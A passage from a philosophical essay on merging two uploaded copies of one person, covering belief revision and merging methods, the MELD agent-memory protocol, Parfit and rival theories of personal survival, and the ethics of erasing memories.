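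Ines needs a ranking to choose which belief to give up. Peter Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how entrenched they are and giving up the least entrenched first. If "he isn't dishonest" is her least entrenched belief, she ends up condemning him. If it is "he hid invoices", she ends up doubting what B found. If it is her old principle about people who hide invoices, she ends up more forgiving than either copy was.

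Logic puts some limits on the ranking. If one belief implies another, the implied belief has to be at least as entrenched, because Ines can't give it up and keep the belief that implies it. For example, she can't be readier to give up "he hid invoices" than "he hid invoices in March". But logic doesn't rank the three beliefs above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more entrenched belief is the one more useful in inquiry or deliberation, so laws of nature should generally outrank single facts. By that standard, Ines would probably keep her general principle, but she would still have to choose between A's opinion of the partner and B's missing invoices.

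Which other beliefs disappear depends on which ones she holds for their own sake. The encyclopedia describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to. Similarly, two copies could answer every question the same way on the day of the merge but differ after the engineers removed the same belief from each.

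For the same reason, the engineers should work from a list of such basic beliefs and not from everything that follows from them. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If the engineers pooled the beliefs of any two copies who disagreed about anything and then added all the logical consequences, they would always get the same useless collection of all statements.

Putting a deleted belief back also doesn't always undo the deletion. Suppose Ines gives up the belief that B ever had a business partner. She must then also give up the belief that B cheated her business partner, since it implies that B had one. If Ines later restores the belief that B had a partner, the belief about the cheating doesn't come back with it. The original theory includes a principle called recovery, on which it would come back, and logicians have argued about this principle more than any other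 in the theory. In one of the encyclopedia's counterexamples, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and then hears from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. Learning that she had a child is no reason to believe again that she had a son and a daughter. If Ines wants to be able to undo a deletion, she should keep a saved state rather than rely on restoring the deleted belief.

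### Finding the nearest compromise

Contraction starts with one body of beliefs, so the engineers have to pool A's and B's beliefs first, and the number of copies that held each belief then has no effect on the result. The related theory of belief revision distinguishes existing beliefs from new information, but in its standard form it always keeps the new information. If the engineers treated A's beliefs as existing and B's as new, the merge would favour B.

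Belief merging treats the copies as equally reliable sources. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews methods for choosing, from every possible set of answers, the one closest to what the sources believe. A common measure of distance is the number of questions on which two sets of answers differ.

Suppose Ines had a third copy made, C, and the merge has to settle whether the partner is honest and whether the firm is sound. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, A and C both answer (1,1), and B answers (0,0).

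| Possible result | Distance from A | Distance from C | Distance from B | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the engineers minimize the total distance, they get (1,1), and B's view disappears entirely. If they minimize the largest distance from any one copy, so that no copy has to give up too much, (1,0) and (0,1) tie. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe the first method as a majority method, which aims to satisfy the group as a whole. They prefer a refinement of the second, which breaks ties by comparing the second-largest distance, then the third, and so on. In this case, the refinement still leaves (1,0) and (0,1) tied.

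If the merged Ines accepts the tie, she believes that either the partner is honest or the firm is sound, but not both, without knowing which. Although the method is meant to be fair to every copy, all three would have rejected this belief, because they thought the two claims were either both true or both false.

Engineers can prevent this by constraining the result, for example by requiring that the firm is sound if and only if the partner is honest. Only (1,1) and (0,0) then remain. Their worst distances are equal, so the simple worst-distance method can't choose between them. The refined version selects (1,1), because only one copy is at distance 2 from it, while two are at distance 2 from (0,0). Being fair to each copy now gives the same result as following the majority.

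Without C, total distance cannot separate the four possible results, because each is at a total distance of 2 from A and B. The merged Ines would therefore have no opinion on either question. One more copy with A's opinions would decide both in A's favour, which is a serious weakness if copies are easy to make. Konieczny and Pino Pérez define a majority method partly by the condition that any group prevails if its views are repeated often enough. That is reasonable for independent witnesses, but somebody could make five duplicates of A on the morning of the merge, and they would add no new evidence about the partner. The simple worst-distance method ignores such duplicates because it considers only the largest distance, which they do not change.

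They also list conditions that any reasonable merging method should meet. If all the sources are compatible with each other and with the constraints, the result should keep everything they believe. When there are only two sources, A and B, the method must not favour either one, so a result compatible with A's beliefs must also be compatible with B's. Where A and B contradict each other, no method that meets this condition can keep only A's side. To do that, the engineers would need a reason to give up the assumption that the copies are equally reliable.

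*Disjunctive Merging* defines merging for goals as well as beliefs, so the two questions above could have been whether to keep the firm and whether to move in with the sister. Equal reliability is harder to interpret for goals. A witness can be reliable about whether invoices are missing, but it isn't clear what would make B a reliable source of goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that models of belief change seem to need some changes to handle preferences.

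### Majorities that contradict themselves

With three or more copies, judging each content separately by majority can produce an inconsistent mind, even if every copy is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma.

Suppose the three copies are trying to decide whether they owe the business partner compensation. They all accept that they do if and only if B deceived him and he lost money as a result. A thinks both things happened. B admits the deception but thinks the partner lost no money by it. C thinks the partner lost money, but that what B told him was true.

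| | B deceived him | He lost money by it | We owe him compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A merged Ines with the majority's answers would believe that she had deceived him, that he had lost money as a result, and that she owed him nothing. She would also accept the principle that makes these beliefs contradictory, since all three copies accept it.

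The copies could vote only on the premises and work out the conclusion from them, in which case they owe the partner compensation. Or they could vote only on the conclusion, in which case they don't, but they would then have to reject one of the premises even though a majority accepts each of them. Both procedures are consistent, and whether the partner is compensated depends on which one they use. Anyone who knew the copies' opinions in advance could pick the procedure that gave the answer they wanted.

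The distance methods avoid the contradiction if the engineers add the principle as a constraint, but they settle the debt only if the engineers leave the conclusion out of the count. If they count all three columns, A's answers differ from B's on two questions and from C's on two, for a total distance of 4. B's and C's answers also have totals of 4, and the only other permitted set, "no" to everything, has a total of 5. The copies' three original views therefore tie, and choosing the smallest worst distance gives the same tie. If the engineers count only the two premises, A's answers have a total of 2 and B's and C's have 3 each, so the merged Ines owes the money.

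### Keeping both sides of a contradiction

So far the methods have all tried to make the merged mind consistent. Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, take a different approach for software agents. MELD is a protocol for combining the memory stores of several agents, in which each memory is a written claim. When a claim arrives from another agent, the receiving store compares it with what is already there, and there are five possible outcomes:

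| Outcome | When it happens | What the store does |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The claim is out of date or no longer active | Leaves it out and records the decision |
| Insert | Nothing in the store is related to it | Adds it as new |
| Conflict | It contradicts a related claim | Keeps both and links them as contradictory |
| Merge | It means the same as an existing claim in the same context | Keeps both wordings but marks one as the current version |
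| Relate | It is related but distinct | Keeps both and links them |

The software scores how similar two claims are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1, and a separate language model judges whether they contradict each other. In the paper's main example, a European store contains the claim that a company must keep customer data for seven years. A reworded version has a similarity of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90, so the software merges the two. It doesn't merge the identical rule from the company's American branch, because that rule applies in a different jurisdiction, and the store only records that the two are related. A European claim that the company must delete the data after two years contradicts the first, so the store keeps both and links them as a conflict. If a body with enough authority later overrules one of the claims, that claim's status changes, but it stays in the store.

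This order of steps is useful for a merge of minds because the software checks for a contradiction before it considers merging two claims, so it won't combine similar claims that it has detected as contradictory. Lovén and colleagues regard wrongly combining two distinct facts as the most dangerous error. In a test with 104 pairs of claims that they had constructed, MELD wrongly combined one of the 78 pairs that should have stayed separate. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. It detected 96% of the contradictions, but about a quarter of the pairs it flagged as contradictory weren't. In a more natural sample of 48 pairs, it detected all eight contradictions, but only 38% of its flags were correct. A merged Ines with a similar detector would have to sort through many false conflicts, though this is probably better than losing a real one without noticing.

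The team also tested whether the combined store was useful by dividing the facts needed to answer 200 questions among three stores and merging them. The merged store returned 63.0% of the relevant facts among its top five results, compared with 61.9% for a single central store and 59.5% when the team simply pooled everything. In another test, stores received conflicting status updates while they were out of contact. After contact resumed, the stores had the same status for every claim in all 30 trials, compared with 11 trials when the latest update to arrive overwrote earlier ones.

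However, they agree only on status. The links between claims depend on the order in which the claims arrive. When the team delivered the same 16 claims in 200 random orders, they got 177 different networks of links, and searches returned different results. If a mind worked similarly, loading A's 100 days before B's could produce a different Ines from loading B's first, even if she kept the same memories.

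MELD can also miss contradictions, because it normally compares an incoming claim with only the most relevant claim in the store, and never with more than two. It would probably miss the conflict among the three beliefs about the invoices, since no two of them contradict each other. Lovén and colleagues also report that they set the similarity threshold using only nine pairs of claims, and that it doesn't carry over to every model that measures similarity. They note that the protocol assumes honest participants, so a malicious agent could add false claims or overstate its authority.

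All of this applies to written claims. B's distrust isn't one, so a contradiction link can't stop it from affecting how the merged Ines treats people. Even with claims, keeping both sides only postpones the choice. The company can store the seven-year rule and the two-year rule together, but after two years it has to either delete the data or keep it.

### Where the ranking comes from

When someone finally has to choose, Lovén and colleagues suggest preferring the claim with more authority, then the more recent one, then the one with more evidence. They don't claim this order is right, and they leave open which rule should settle a conflict. The order fits A and B badly. Neither copy has authority over the other. A more recent belief is often better when the world has changed, but B's opinion of her partner isn't better than A's just because she formed it last week. Only the evidence seems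 relevant to whether the partner hid the invoices, and it can't settle whether Ines should be bold or cautious.

Every method in this section needs outside information about how much each content should count. Parfit's rule needs strengths, and a strong attitude can be a bad one. Contraction needs a ranking. The distance methods count every question equally, so a disagreement about the day of the funeral matters as much as one about whether to look after the sister. Engineers could weight the questions differently, but someone would have to choose the weights. Consistency alone can't settle the choice, because all three ways of resolving the beliefs about the partner are consistent and at most one of them is true.

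These methods are no help with B's memory of the fraud. They would all simply keep it, since it contradicts nothing.

For the invoices, at least, there is a good reason to trust B's belief less than A's. B was cheating her partner during the weeks when she came to believe he was dishonest, and people who are cheating someone have a motive to think badly of him. The engineers could learn this only by looking at how B formed her belief, so they should do that before they delete her memory of the fraud.

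## How much of each copy survives, and what continuity is worth

Suppose the engineers leave out only B's distrust and her memory of the fraud. The merged Ines would have nearly all of B's memories and most of her character. B might still want to know whether she will wake up after the merge, or only someone who remembers being her.

### Whether a merge is like death

Parfit admits that some people would regard fusion as death. He thinks this is less absurd than regarding division as death, because the people who result from division are at first just like the original person, whereas the person who results from fusion isn't wholly like either of those who fused. But he offers two comparisons against the view that fusion is death.

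One comparison is with treatments that many people welcome, which change some of a person's characteristics and desires, as fusion does. He writes that only the very self-satisfied would think of such changes as death. B might be glad to lose her distrust, as a shy person might be glad to lose her shyness.

The other comparison is with marriage. Someone about to fuse has as much control over what the resulting person will do as someone about to marry has over what the couple will do, and she can choose her partner just as carefully. Parfit (1984) mentions marriage again in *Reasons and Persons* to separate two meanings of "the same person". A man may believe he won't be the same person after his wedding, meaning that his character will change. He doesn't expect to die, because someone living after the wedding will still be him.

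Neither comparison fits A and B very well. Treatment leaves as many patients as there were before, and a married couple is still two people, who can divorce. The merge leaves one mind where there were two. If A and B could each expect another 40 years, they have 80 years ahead of them between them, while the merged Ines has 40. Parfit's defence of division suggests that this is a real loss. He compares a man who regards division as death to someone who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and regards taking it as death. The only difference with division is that the extra years run at the same time. But if division adds years, fusion takes them away, even when the engineers delete nothing, so a merge could be a great loss without killing anyone.

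Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on what the copies were doing with their separate lives. Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, lists some drawbacks of division. Both resulting people would want to write the same book, but it would be pointless for both to do so, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. Merging would solve these problems. But he also describes someone who badly wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher. If he divides, each resulting person can pursue one career and be proud of the other's success. A and B are more like this second case, since one has been caring for people and the other has been running a firm.

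Parfit suggests that two people could check their compatibility by "trial fusion". Uploads could try this on spare copies, but if A and B then decided against merging, the merged copy would already exist as a third mind, and she might not agree that she was only a trial.

The philosopher Grant Gillett objected that fusion is hard even to imagine. Parfit, in *A Response*, agreed that the case "raises many doubts" and said he had given it little more than a glance for that reason. He also accepted that our concepts may not apply if a thought experiment removes too many of the natural facts behind them. He still thought such cases useful for finding out what people believe about themselves, but preferred simpler ones, such as a machine that destroys a person and builds a replica elsewhere.

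This is a significant concession, because in 1971 fusion was one of Parfit's two examples for the claim that survival comes in degrees. Some of the difficulty is smaller for A and B, who share a childhood. But Gillett ends his paper by saying that he understands his life through his dealings with other people, as a vulnerable creature of flesh and blood with responsibilities. If he is right, a list of memories and traits could leave out much of what A has. Her bond with the friend's sister, for example, depends partly on whether the sister accepts the merged Ines as the woman who made the promise.

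### What the main theories of survival imply

Philosophers disagree about what B needs in order to survive. The table applies seven theories to two possible merges. In one, the engineers delete nothing. In the other, they keep all of A and delete everything B acquired during her 100 days.

| Theory | What counts | Nothing deleted | B's 100 days deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of connectedness | How many of B's memories, intentions and traits carry over | B keeps nearly everything that matters | B loses what she became and keeps what she shared with A |
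| Overlapping persons | Whether a later mind is part of the same person | Two persons survive and share one mind | One of the two persons ends |
| Closest continuer | Whether a later mind continues B more closely than any rival does | Neither copy survives if they contribute equally | A survives and B doesn't |
| Same body | Whether B's brain or hardware carries on | Depends on the machine | Depends on the machine |
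| Same stream | Whether B's experience flows on unbroken | Depends on how the engineers merge | Depends on how the engineers merge |
| Narrative | Whether B's life fits into a story the later mind can tell as her own | B survives if both lives fit into one story | B's part drops out of the story |
| Time-relative interests | How much reason B has now to care about the later mind | Almost as much as about her own future | Much less |

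The theory of degrees is Parfit's. He thinks that once B knows which of her memories and traits will go into the merged Ines, she may already know everything, and "Will it be me?" can then be an empty question. His best argument for this in *Reasons and Persons* is the Combined Spectrum, in which he imagines surgeons replacing his cells with cells like those Greta Garbo had at 30. If they replace a few, he wakes up with a liking for acting and one or two apparent memories of her life. If they replace them all, the person who wakes up is just like Garbo and has no connection with him. Somewhere between these cases he stops existing, but it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells could make the difference.

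The engineers could plan a similar series for Ines, with 101 possible merges that take 0%, 1%, 2% and so on of the recent material from B and the rest from A. If A's survival is all or nothing, one of those single percentage points may kill her. Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* mentions an objection by Roy Sorensen, based on the view that vague terms have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. Parfit finds such a boundary harder to believe in than the idea that the question of survival is empty. Suikkanen also cites Susan Wolf, Robert Adams and Mark Johnston, who argue that people would matter just as much even if Parfit were right about what they are. So B could agree that she consists only of physical and psychological connections and still think that ending her would be as bad as ending anyone else.

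David Lewis tried to keep survival all or nothing by changing how we count people. On his account, a person is made up of stages that are all connected to each other, and includes every stage that can be added without breaking this rule. A's stages aren't connected to B's, so Ines was two persons all along, one made up of the original, A and the merged Ines, and the other of the original, B and the merged Ines. They share the 40 years before the copying and everything after the merge. If the engineers delete B's 100 days, the merged Ines is no longer connected to B, and the person who includes B ends on the day of the merge.

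Lewis hoped in this way to agree with Parfit that mental connection is what matters in survival, and with common sense that identity is. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, replies that a person can still have one without the other, and his argument also applies to Ines. On the day before the copying, the present stage of the person who will end with B is mentally connected to the merged Ines, but the merged Ines is not one of that person's stages. She therefore has what matters if that is mental connection, but not if it is identity.

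Lewis's way of counting people also has strange moral effects. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, describe six people sharing a cherry pie. The first sixth gives anyone who eats it 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the last, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the six will be divided into 100 people next week. On Lewis's account, all 100 already exist and share her body. If the other five give her their slices, they lose 160 units in total, but each of the 100 gains 31, which makes 3,100. Anyone who wants to maximize total wellbeing, added up person by person, should therefore give her the whole pie.

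The same thing happens in a merge. If two persons share the merged Ines, each of her pleasant afternoons counts twice. If the engineers delete B's 100 days, each counts once. They could therefore double the moral weight of the rest of her life by preserving just enough of B, which is absurd. Briggs and Nolan find it more promising to measure the wellbeing of stages instead of persons, so that an afternoon counts once however many persons share it. They note an objection from Michael Slote and David Velleman, who think a life that improves can be better than one that gets worse, even if both contain equally good moments. B might well care whether her story ends with the fraud or with her making up for it.

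Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory gives a different odd result. On this theory, a later person is the same as an earlier one if she continues the earlier one closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. The merged Ines has no rivals, so she seems to be the closest continuer of both copies. But she can't be identical to both, since A and B were two different people. The obvious repair is to also ask which copy is her closest predecessor. If A and B contribute equally, neither is the closest, so neither survives. If the engineers then delete one small thing that B contributed, A becomes the closest predecessor and survives. So A would have a reason to want them to delete something of B's, even something harmless.

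Parfit discusses a requirement from the philosopher Bernard Williams that rules this out. Because identity is so important, it should not depend on a trivial fact. *Personal identity and division* (Speaks, 2018) describes a patient who can be saved only if surgeons transplant half of her brain, and each half has a 0.6 chance of success. If they try both halves, the chance that at least one person wakes up rises to 0.84, but the chance that exactly one does falls to 0.48. If a double success means that she doesn't survive, and survival in that sense is what matters, she should ask the surgeons to try only one half, which almost nobody would choose.

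For people who tie survival to a body, the amount deleted doesn't affect who survives. On the simplest serious version of this view, which Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a person survives as long as enough of her brain does and nobody else gets an equal share of it. Someone who believes this would probably regard uploading itself as death, so that neither A nor B was ever the woman who had the copy made. The view could be adapted to computers by tying survival to the machine a mind runs on. If the merged mind then runs on A's machine, A survives and B doesn't, regardless of how much of each the engineers keep.

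An argument from Williams gives some support to the idea that B continues with her machine. Suppose a surgeon tells you that he will hurt you, but will first replace your memories and character with somebody else's. Most people would still dread the pain. B might similarly dread what will happen on her machine, even if she knows that none of her memories will be there. But a machine seems less essential to B than a brain is to a person. Someone could move her to another machine overnight without her noticing, and it would be strange to tell her in the morning that she had died.

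The idea that survival depends on a continuous stream of consciousness, which Barry Dainton defends, avoids this problem. On this view, how the minds are merged matters more than what is kept. If the engineers connect the two running minds until they share one consciousness, and only then delete what they don't want, B survives because her stream continues in the merged mind. If they instead switch B off and copy what they want from her into A, her stream stops and she doesn't survive, even if they copy everything. Both methods might produce the same merged Ines. That is awkward for the theory, since neither she nor anyone who met her could tell whether B had died. A cautious B would still have good reason to ask for the connection, because she loses nothing by it if the theory is false.

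Marya Schechtman's narrative view is more useful for deciding what to delete. She holds that an experience belongs to a person's identity to the extent that it fits into an intelligible story of her life that respects the basic facts. The merged Ines could say, "For 100 days I lived two lives, and in one of them I cheated a friend," which is unusual but intelligible. If the engineers delete the fraud, she may not understand why her old partner won't speak to her, and if she concludes that she has always been honest, her story is false. Deleting a dull week at the office would hardly affect her story, so two deletions of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. The weakness of this view is that deleting the awkward parts of a life often makes it easier to narrate.

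Jeff McMahan uses time-relative interests to measure how much reason someone has now, for her own sake, to care about a future good, not to determine who survives. The reason is stronger when the good is greater, and weaker when she will have little mental connection with the person who enjoys it. (McMahan also gives weight to the survival of the same brain, which an upload lacks.) Suppose the merged Ines has 40 good years ahead. Those years are worth 36 to B if her connection with the merged Ines would be 0.9, but only 12 if deletion lowers it to 0.3. B should then compare this with what would happen otherwise. If she could have carried on alone for 40 years, with a connection of 0.9 to that future, she loses 24 through the deletion. If someone was about to switch her off anyway, she gains 12 even from the merge that deletes most of her.

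### Deleting everything B became

B's 100 days are about 0.7% of the 14,700 days she remembers, but they are everything that makes her different from A. If the engineers delete them all, the merged Ines will be exactly as she would have been if B had never existed.

Speaks quotes a case of Parfit's that makes this seem fairly mild. Someone who takes a certain kind of sleeping pill can stay awake for an hour and, in the morning, remember nothing of the second half of it. Parfit says that during that half hour the person is on a psychological branch-line, because nobody will later remember what he is thinking. If he solves a practical problem then, he has to write himself a letter, because he won't remember what he intended to do. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found such a letter under his razor. People don't find the prospect terrifying, and Speaks suggests that remembering the half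 hour would be only a little better.

In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a machine scans a man on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars. The scan damages the man's heart, so he will die within days, while the replica has another 40 years to live. The replica promises to love the man's wife, look after his children and finish his book. Parfit argues that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, although it is natural to feel that the promise is only some consolation and that he faces something nearly as bad as ordinary death.

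The two cases are very similar. In both, a person has a short stretch of experience that nobody will remember, while someone who shares the rest of his past carries on. The main difference is that the man on Earth exists at the same time as his replica and can talk to him, which he couldn't do with his future self. Speaks doubts that this overlap matters much, because two streams of thought also exist at once in Parfit's exam example, and nobody is frightened by that.

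If Ines had never made a copy, but had lived B's 100 days herself and the engineers had then restored her from the state saved just before them, we would call her loss amnesia, though a severe case. In the merge, too, someone wakes up with memories of Ines's first 14,600 days and none of B's 100. The only mental difference is that she also remembers A's 100 days, and it would be surprising if these extra memories turned amnesia into death. People who believe that survival depends on a body or a stream can still distinguish the two cases by pointing to a different machine or an interrupted stream, but those who think only psychological links count cannot.

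But amnesia can still be harmful. If A and B split at 40 and live apart for 20 years before the merge, the deletion removes a third of B's remembered life. She may have married and had children who are now adults. Restoring a 60-year-old to her state at 40 would be a catastrophe even on her own machine, and her children might reasonably say that they had lost their mother. Amnesia on this scale is close to death in most of the ways that people care about. After only 100 days apart, amnesia still seems a better comparison than death, and there is probably no particular day when that changes.

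Hanson forecasts a society of copied minds in which people make short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do a few hours' work and then end or retire. He suggests that they might think of a spur's ending as forgetting a few hours rather than dying. Minds that regarded every such ending as a death would make fewer spurs, and Hanson expects competition to favour minds that are comfortable with the arrangement. Their comfort would therefore be weak evidence that a spur's ending is not a death.

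Parfit's feelings didn't reliably follow his argument. In his reply to Gillett, he admits that in the Branch-Line Case he would find his own conclusion hard to believe. Reconvincing himself "for a while stuns my direct concern", meaning his fear for himself, but his old belief returns when he forgets the arguments. He distinguishes this fear from derivative concern, which comes from caring about other things, such as protecting people he loves. The replica can take over those concerns because he has all the man's intentions. A can't do the same for B because she doesn't know what B started during the 100 days. B could reduce this part of her loss by writing the merged Ines a letter, as Parfit did after taking the pill. The letter could explain what B had promised and to whom, but B might still be afraid for herself.

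### Losing a little at every merge

Now suppose that every 100 days Ines's copies merge and she makes new ones. Each merge drops 2% of the traits that remain from the first Ines, so after n merges the share left is 0.98ⁿ.

| Merges | Time passed | Original traits left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 98% |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 82% |
| 35 | 9.6 years | 49% |
| 100 | 27 years | 13% |

None of these merges breaks psychological continuity. Suikkanen explains that on Parfit's account, each link in the chain must be strong, which requires at least half the number of connections that hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. A merge that drops 2% of the traits stays well above that minimum, assuming the merged Ines also keeps most of her memories and intentions. So continuity could hold even after the merges had removed all her original traits.

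Parfit imagines beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Each individual lives only half a year, so "I" covers too little of the past to be of much use to them. "Ancestral self", his term for anyone earlier in the chain of continuity, covers too much, because after enough seasons everyone alive before a certain date may be an ancestral self of everyone alive after a later one. He suggests they talk of "past selves" instead and treat this as a matter of degree, from "my most recent self" to "hardly one of my past selves".

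Repeated merging increases the number of Lewis's all-or-nothing persons. Briggs and Nolan retell his example of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose memories, ambitions and character change completely every 137 years. If stages of his life belong to the same person only when they are within 137 years of each other, every 137-year stretch is a separate person, and many persons share his body on his 300th birthday. If Ines's stages belong to the same person only when they share at least half of their original traits, each person in her series lasts for 34 merges, or a little over nine years, and a new one begins with each merge.

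Ben Goertzel, who asked in 2012 when two minds should count as versions of one another, was more optimistic about gradual change. He argued that a mind that grows approximately smoothly keeps a continuity of self and can roughly understand the changes as they happen. Losing 2% at a time might be smooth enough. But deletion can make a change harder to understand, because the engineers may remove the memories that would have let Ines notice it, and after the hundredth merge she might be quite sure that she had hardly changed.

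The calculation also assumes that every trait is equally likely to be deleted. If the engineers protect 40 of the 100 original traits and each merge deletes 2% of the remaining unprotected ones, about 70 are left after 35 merges, and the number never falls below 40. When Ines would stop merging also depends on which earlier version she compares herself with. A rule that each merge must keep 90% of the traits present just before it would never stop her, but the same rule applied to a saved state of the first Ines would stop her at the sixth merge, when the share would fall to 89%.

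She might not want to be stopped. People also change a great deal between 20 and 60 without merging, and few would ask to be 20 again. Ines needs some idea of what her connections with the past are worth to decide how strict a rule to adopt.

### How much continuity is worth

If it is sometimes reasonable to delete part of a mind, the value of connectedness must be finite. Otherwise, no benefit could justify losing any of it, and it would be wrong to give up half an hour of memories for a good night's sleep.

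Some people with severe depression choose electroconvulsive therapy although it can erase memories they would rather keep, and this can be a reasonable choice. A might likewise accept a fainter memory of her friend's last weeks if it were the only way to stay well enough to look after the sister. Someone might reply that the half hour was worthless, and that a connection is valuable only if it carries something valuable. On that view, B could give up her distrust without losing anything of value, but A might still have good reason to let some of her valued memories fade.

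The argument implies that the value of connectedness is limited, but doesn't establish where the limit is. Large deletions may be unacceptable even if small ones are acceptable. B's 100 days contain 4,800 half hours, and someone who would give up one of them for a night's sleep can consistently refuse to give up all of them for 4,800 nights' sleep. Friendships and projects stretch over many days, so the loss can grow faster than the number of hours deleted.

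Parfit accepts the inference. In his reply to Lewis, he argues that where what matters holds to a lesser degree, it can't be irrational to care less. Someone may care less about her distant future because few of her present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. Saving for old age is still just as much in her self-interest, he says, because self-interest gives equal weight to every part of a life. He concludes that self-interest is less important than people think. So B could agree to a deletion without being irrational, even if she admitted that it was against her interests. McMahan's measure leads to a similar result, since weaker connections reduce a person's present stake in the future but don't eliminate it. On Schechtman's view, a deletion is only as bad as the damage it does to the story, which may be very slight.

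People who tie survival to a body or a stream of consciousness can consistently reply that a sleeping pill leaves the same body and the same capacity for experience, so someone who takes one gives up none of what matters in survival, and what matters might still have unlimited value. Followers of Lewis or Nozick could say something similar about any deletion too small to end a person, but repeated merges are harder for them because they have to explain how the thirty-fifth merge could end someone's life when it deleted no more than the thirty-fourth.

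The body and stream theories don't have that problem, because Ines can lose every trait and still count as the same person. But almost everyone would think she had suffered a terrible loss, and those who hold these theories need to explain what she lost. If they say her character and memories also matter, they have added a second value, which comes in degrees, and they too have to decide how much of it Ines may trade away.

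Continuity also matters to other people, which Ines may overlook when she works out what it is worth to her. In his reply to Gillett, Parfit imagines that he commits a crime before the scan and the police catch his replica. The judge convicts the replica because he has all the normal psychological connections with the criminal. The replica protests that he can't deserve punishment for something done before he existed, and most of us would agree. Parfit points out that if identity consists only of such connections, and they aren't enough for guilt, it may follow that nobody ever deserves punishment.

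B's partner can see the danger without settling that question. If the engineers delete everything B became, the merged Ines may still have his money, but she can truthfully say that she doesn't remember the fraud, never intended it and has none of the traits that led to it.

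## When it is permissible to discard memories

The partner would hardly be better off if the engineers kept nearly all of B and deleted only her memory of the fraud, because nobody would remember how she took the money.

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than two decades about when people may get rid of their own painful memories. They distinguish erasing a memory, which removes some or all of what a person remembers, from blunting it, which leaves the facts but makes them less painful to recall. Erler (2022), in *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, adds the standard distinction between episodic memory (of a particular experience) and semantic memory (knowledge of facts). So engineers might delete B's memory of the afternoon when she falsified the accounts but leave her knowing that she did it. They may never be able to do any of this cleanly, but assuming they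 can makes the moral question easier to see.

### Whether people may erase their own memories

Much of the debate responds to *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The Council accepted that some memories are painful enough to ruin a life and that there is a strong case for relieving them, but it worried more about where the practice would lead. It imagined a man who witnesses a murder and immediately takes a drug to dull the memory. What people think of an event depends partly on how they feel when they remember it, so he may come to believe, and tell others, that the murder was less terrible than it was.

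It isn't clear how much a judgment depends on the feeling. A retired surgeon can describe a patient's death calmly and still think it was terrible. But she had years to learn from the feeling before it faded. The murder witness had no time, and B would have very little if the engineers blunted her memory of the fraud before she began to regret it.

In *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006), the legal scholar Adam Kolber answers the Council by comparing emotional wounds with physical ones. He argues that since nobody objects when a doctor relieves the pain of a broken leg, anyone who objects to relieving the pain of a memory has to explain the difference. The Council would reply that the pain of a memory often involves a judgment about what happened, which can be right or wrong, whereas the pain of a broken leg involves no judgment about the fall. That seems a fair answer for guilt and grief, but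 it is much weaker for the terror of an assault victim who has nothing left to learn from her nightmares.

Kolber defends a freedom of memory, but he accepts that some memories are very valuable to other people. If an assault victim hastily erases her memory of the crime, the police may be unable to catch the attacker. Liao and Sandberg (2008) argue more generally, in *The normativity of memory modification*, that people may decide for themselves, provided that they don't harm others or themselves in certain ways and have no prima facie duty (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to keep the memory.

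Another argument, which Erler considers, is that it is good to base one's life on reasonably accurate beliefs about one's own past, even for someone who would be happier with false ones. Its supporters often appeal to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people a more pleasant life made up entirely of illusions. Many people say they would refuse to use it. If they are right to refuse, erasing a memory can make someone's life worse even if she never notices that anything is missing.

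In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Joel and Clementine each pay a firm to erase all memory of their relationship. Casey (2020), in *Experience without Memory*, points out that they have apparently done this before, and will go on meeting, falling in love and erasing each other without learning from it. Most viewers think the couple have lost something, even though neither of them feels the loss. Casey also cites a 2016 Pew survey in which nearly three in four Americans expected technologies such as brain implants to arrive before anyone had fully tested or understood them. The implants were for improving concentration, so the survey is only indirect evidence of how people would feel about deleting memories.

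Someone who thinks that only experiences can make a life better or worse will deny that Joel has lost anything. Other critics say that there was little truth to lose, because memory is so unreliable. Erler examines the figures behind this claim. Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked people how they had heard about the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked them again two and a half years later. The second accounts scored an average of 2.95 out of 7 for accuracy, or about 42%. But a study of memories of the September 11 attacks found about 70% accuracy after three years. A score of 42% also more plausibly means that a typical memory is partly right than that 58% of memories are false, and people tend to remember the gist better than the details. B may well have forgotten what her partner was wearing when she lied to him, but she is unlikely to be wrong about having lied, particularly after less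 than 100 days.

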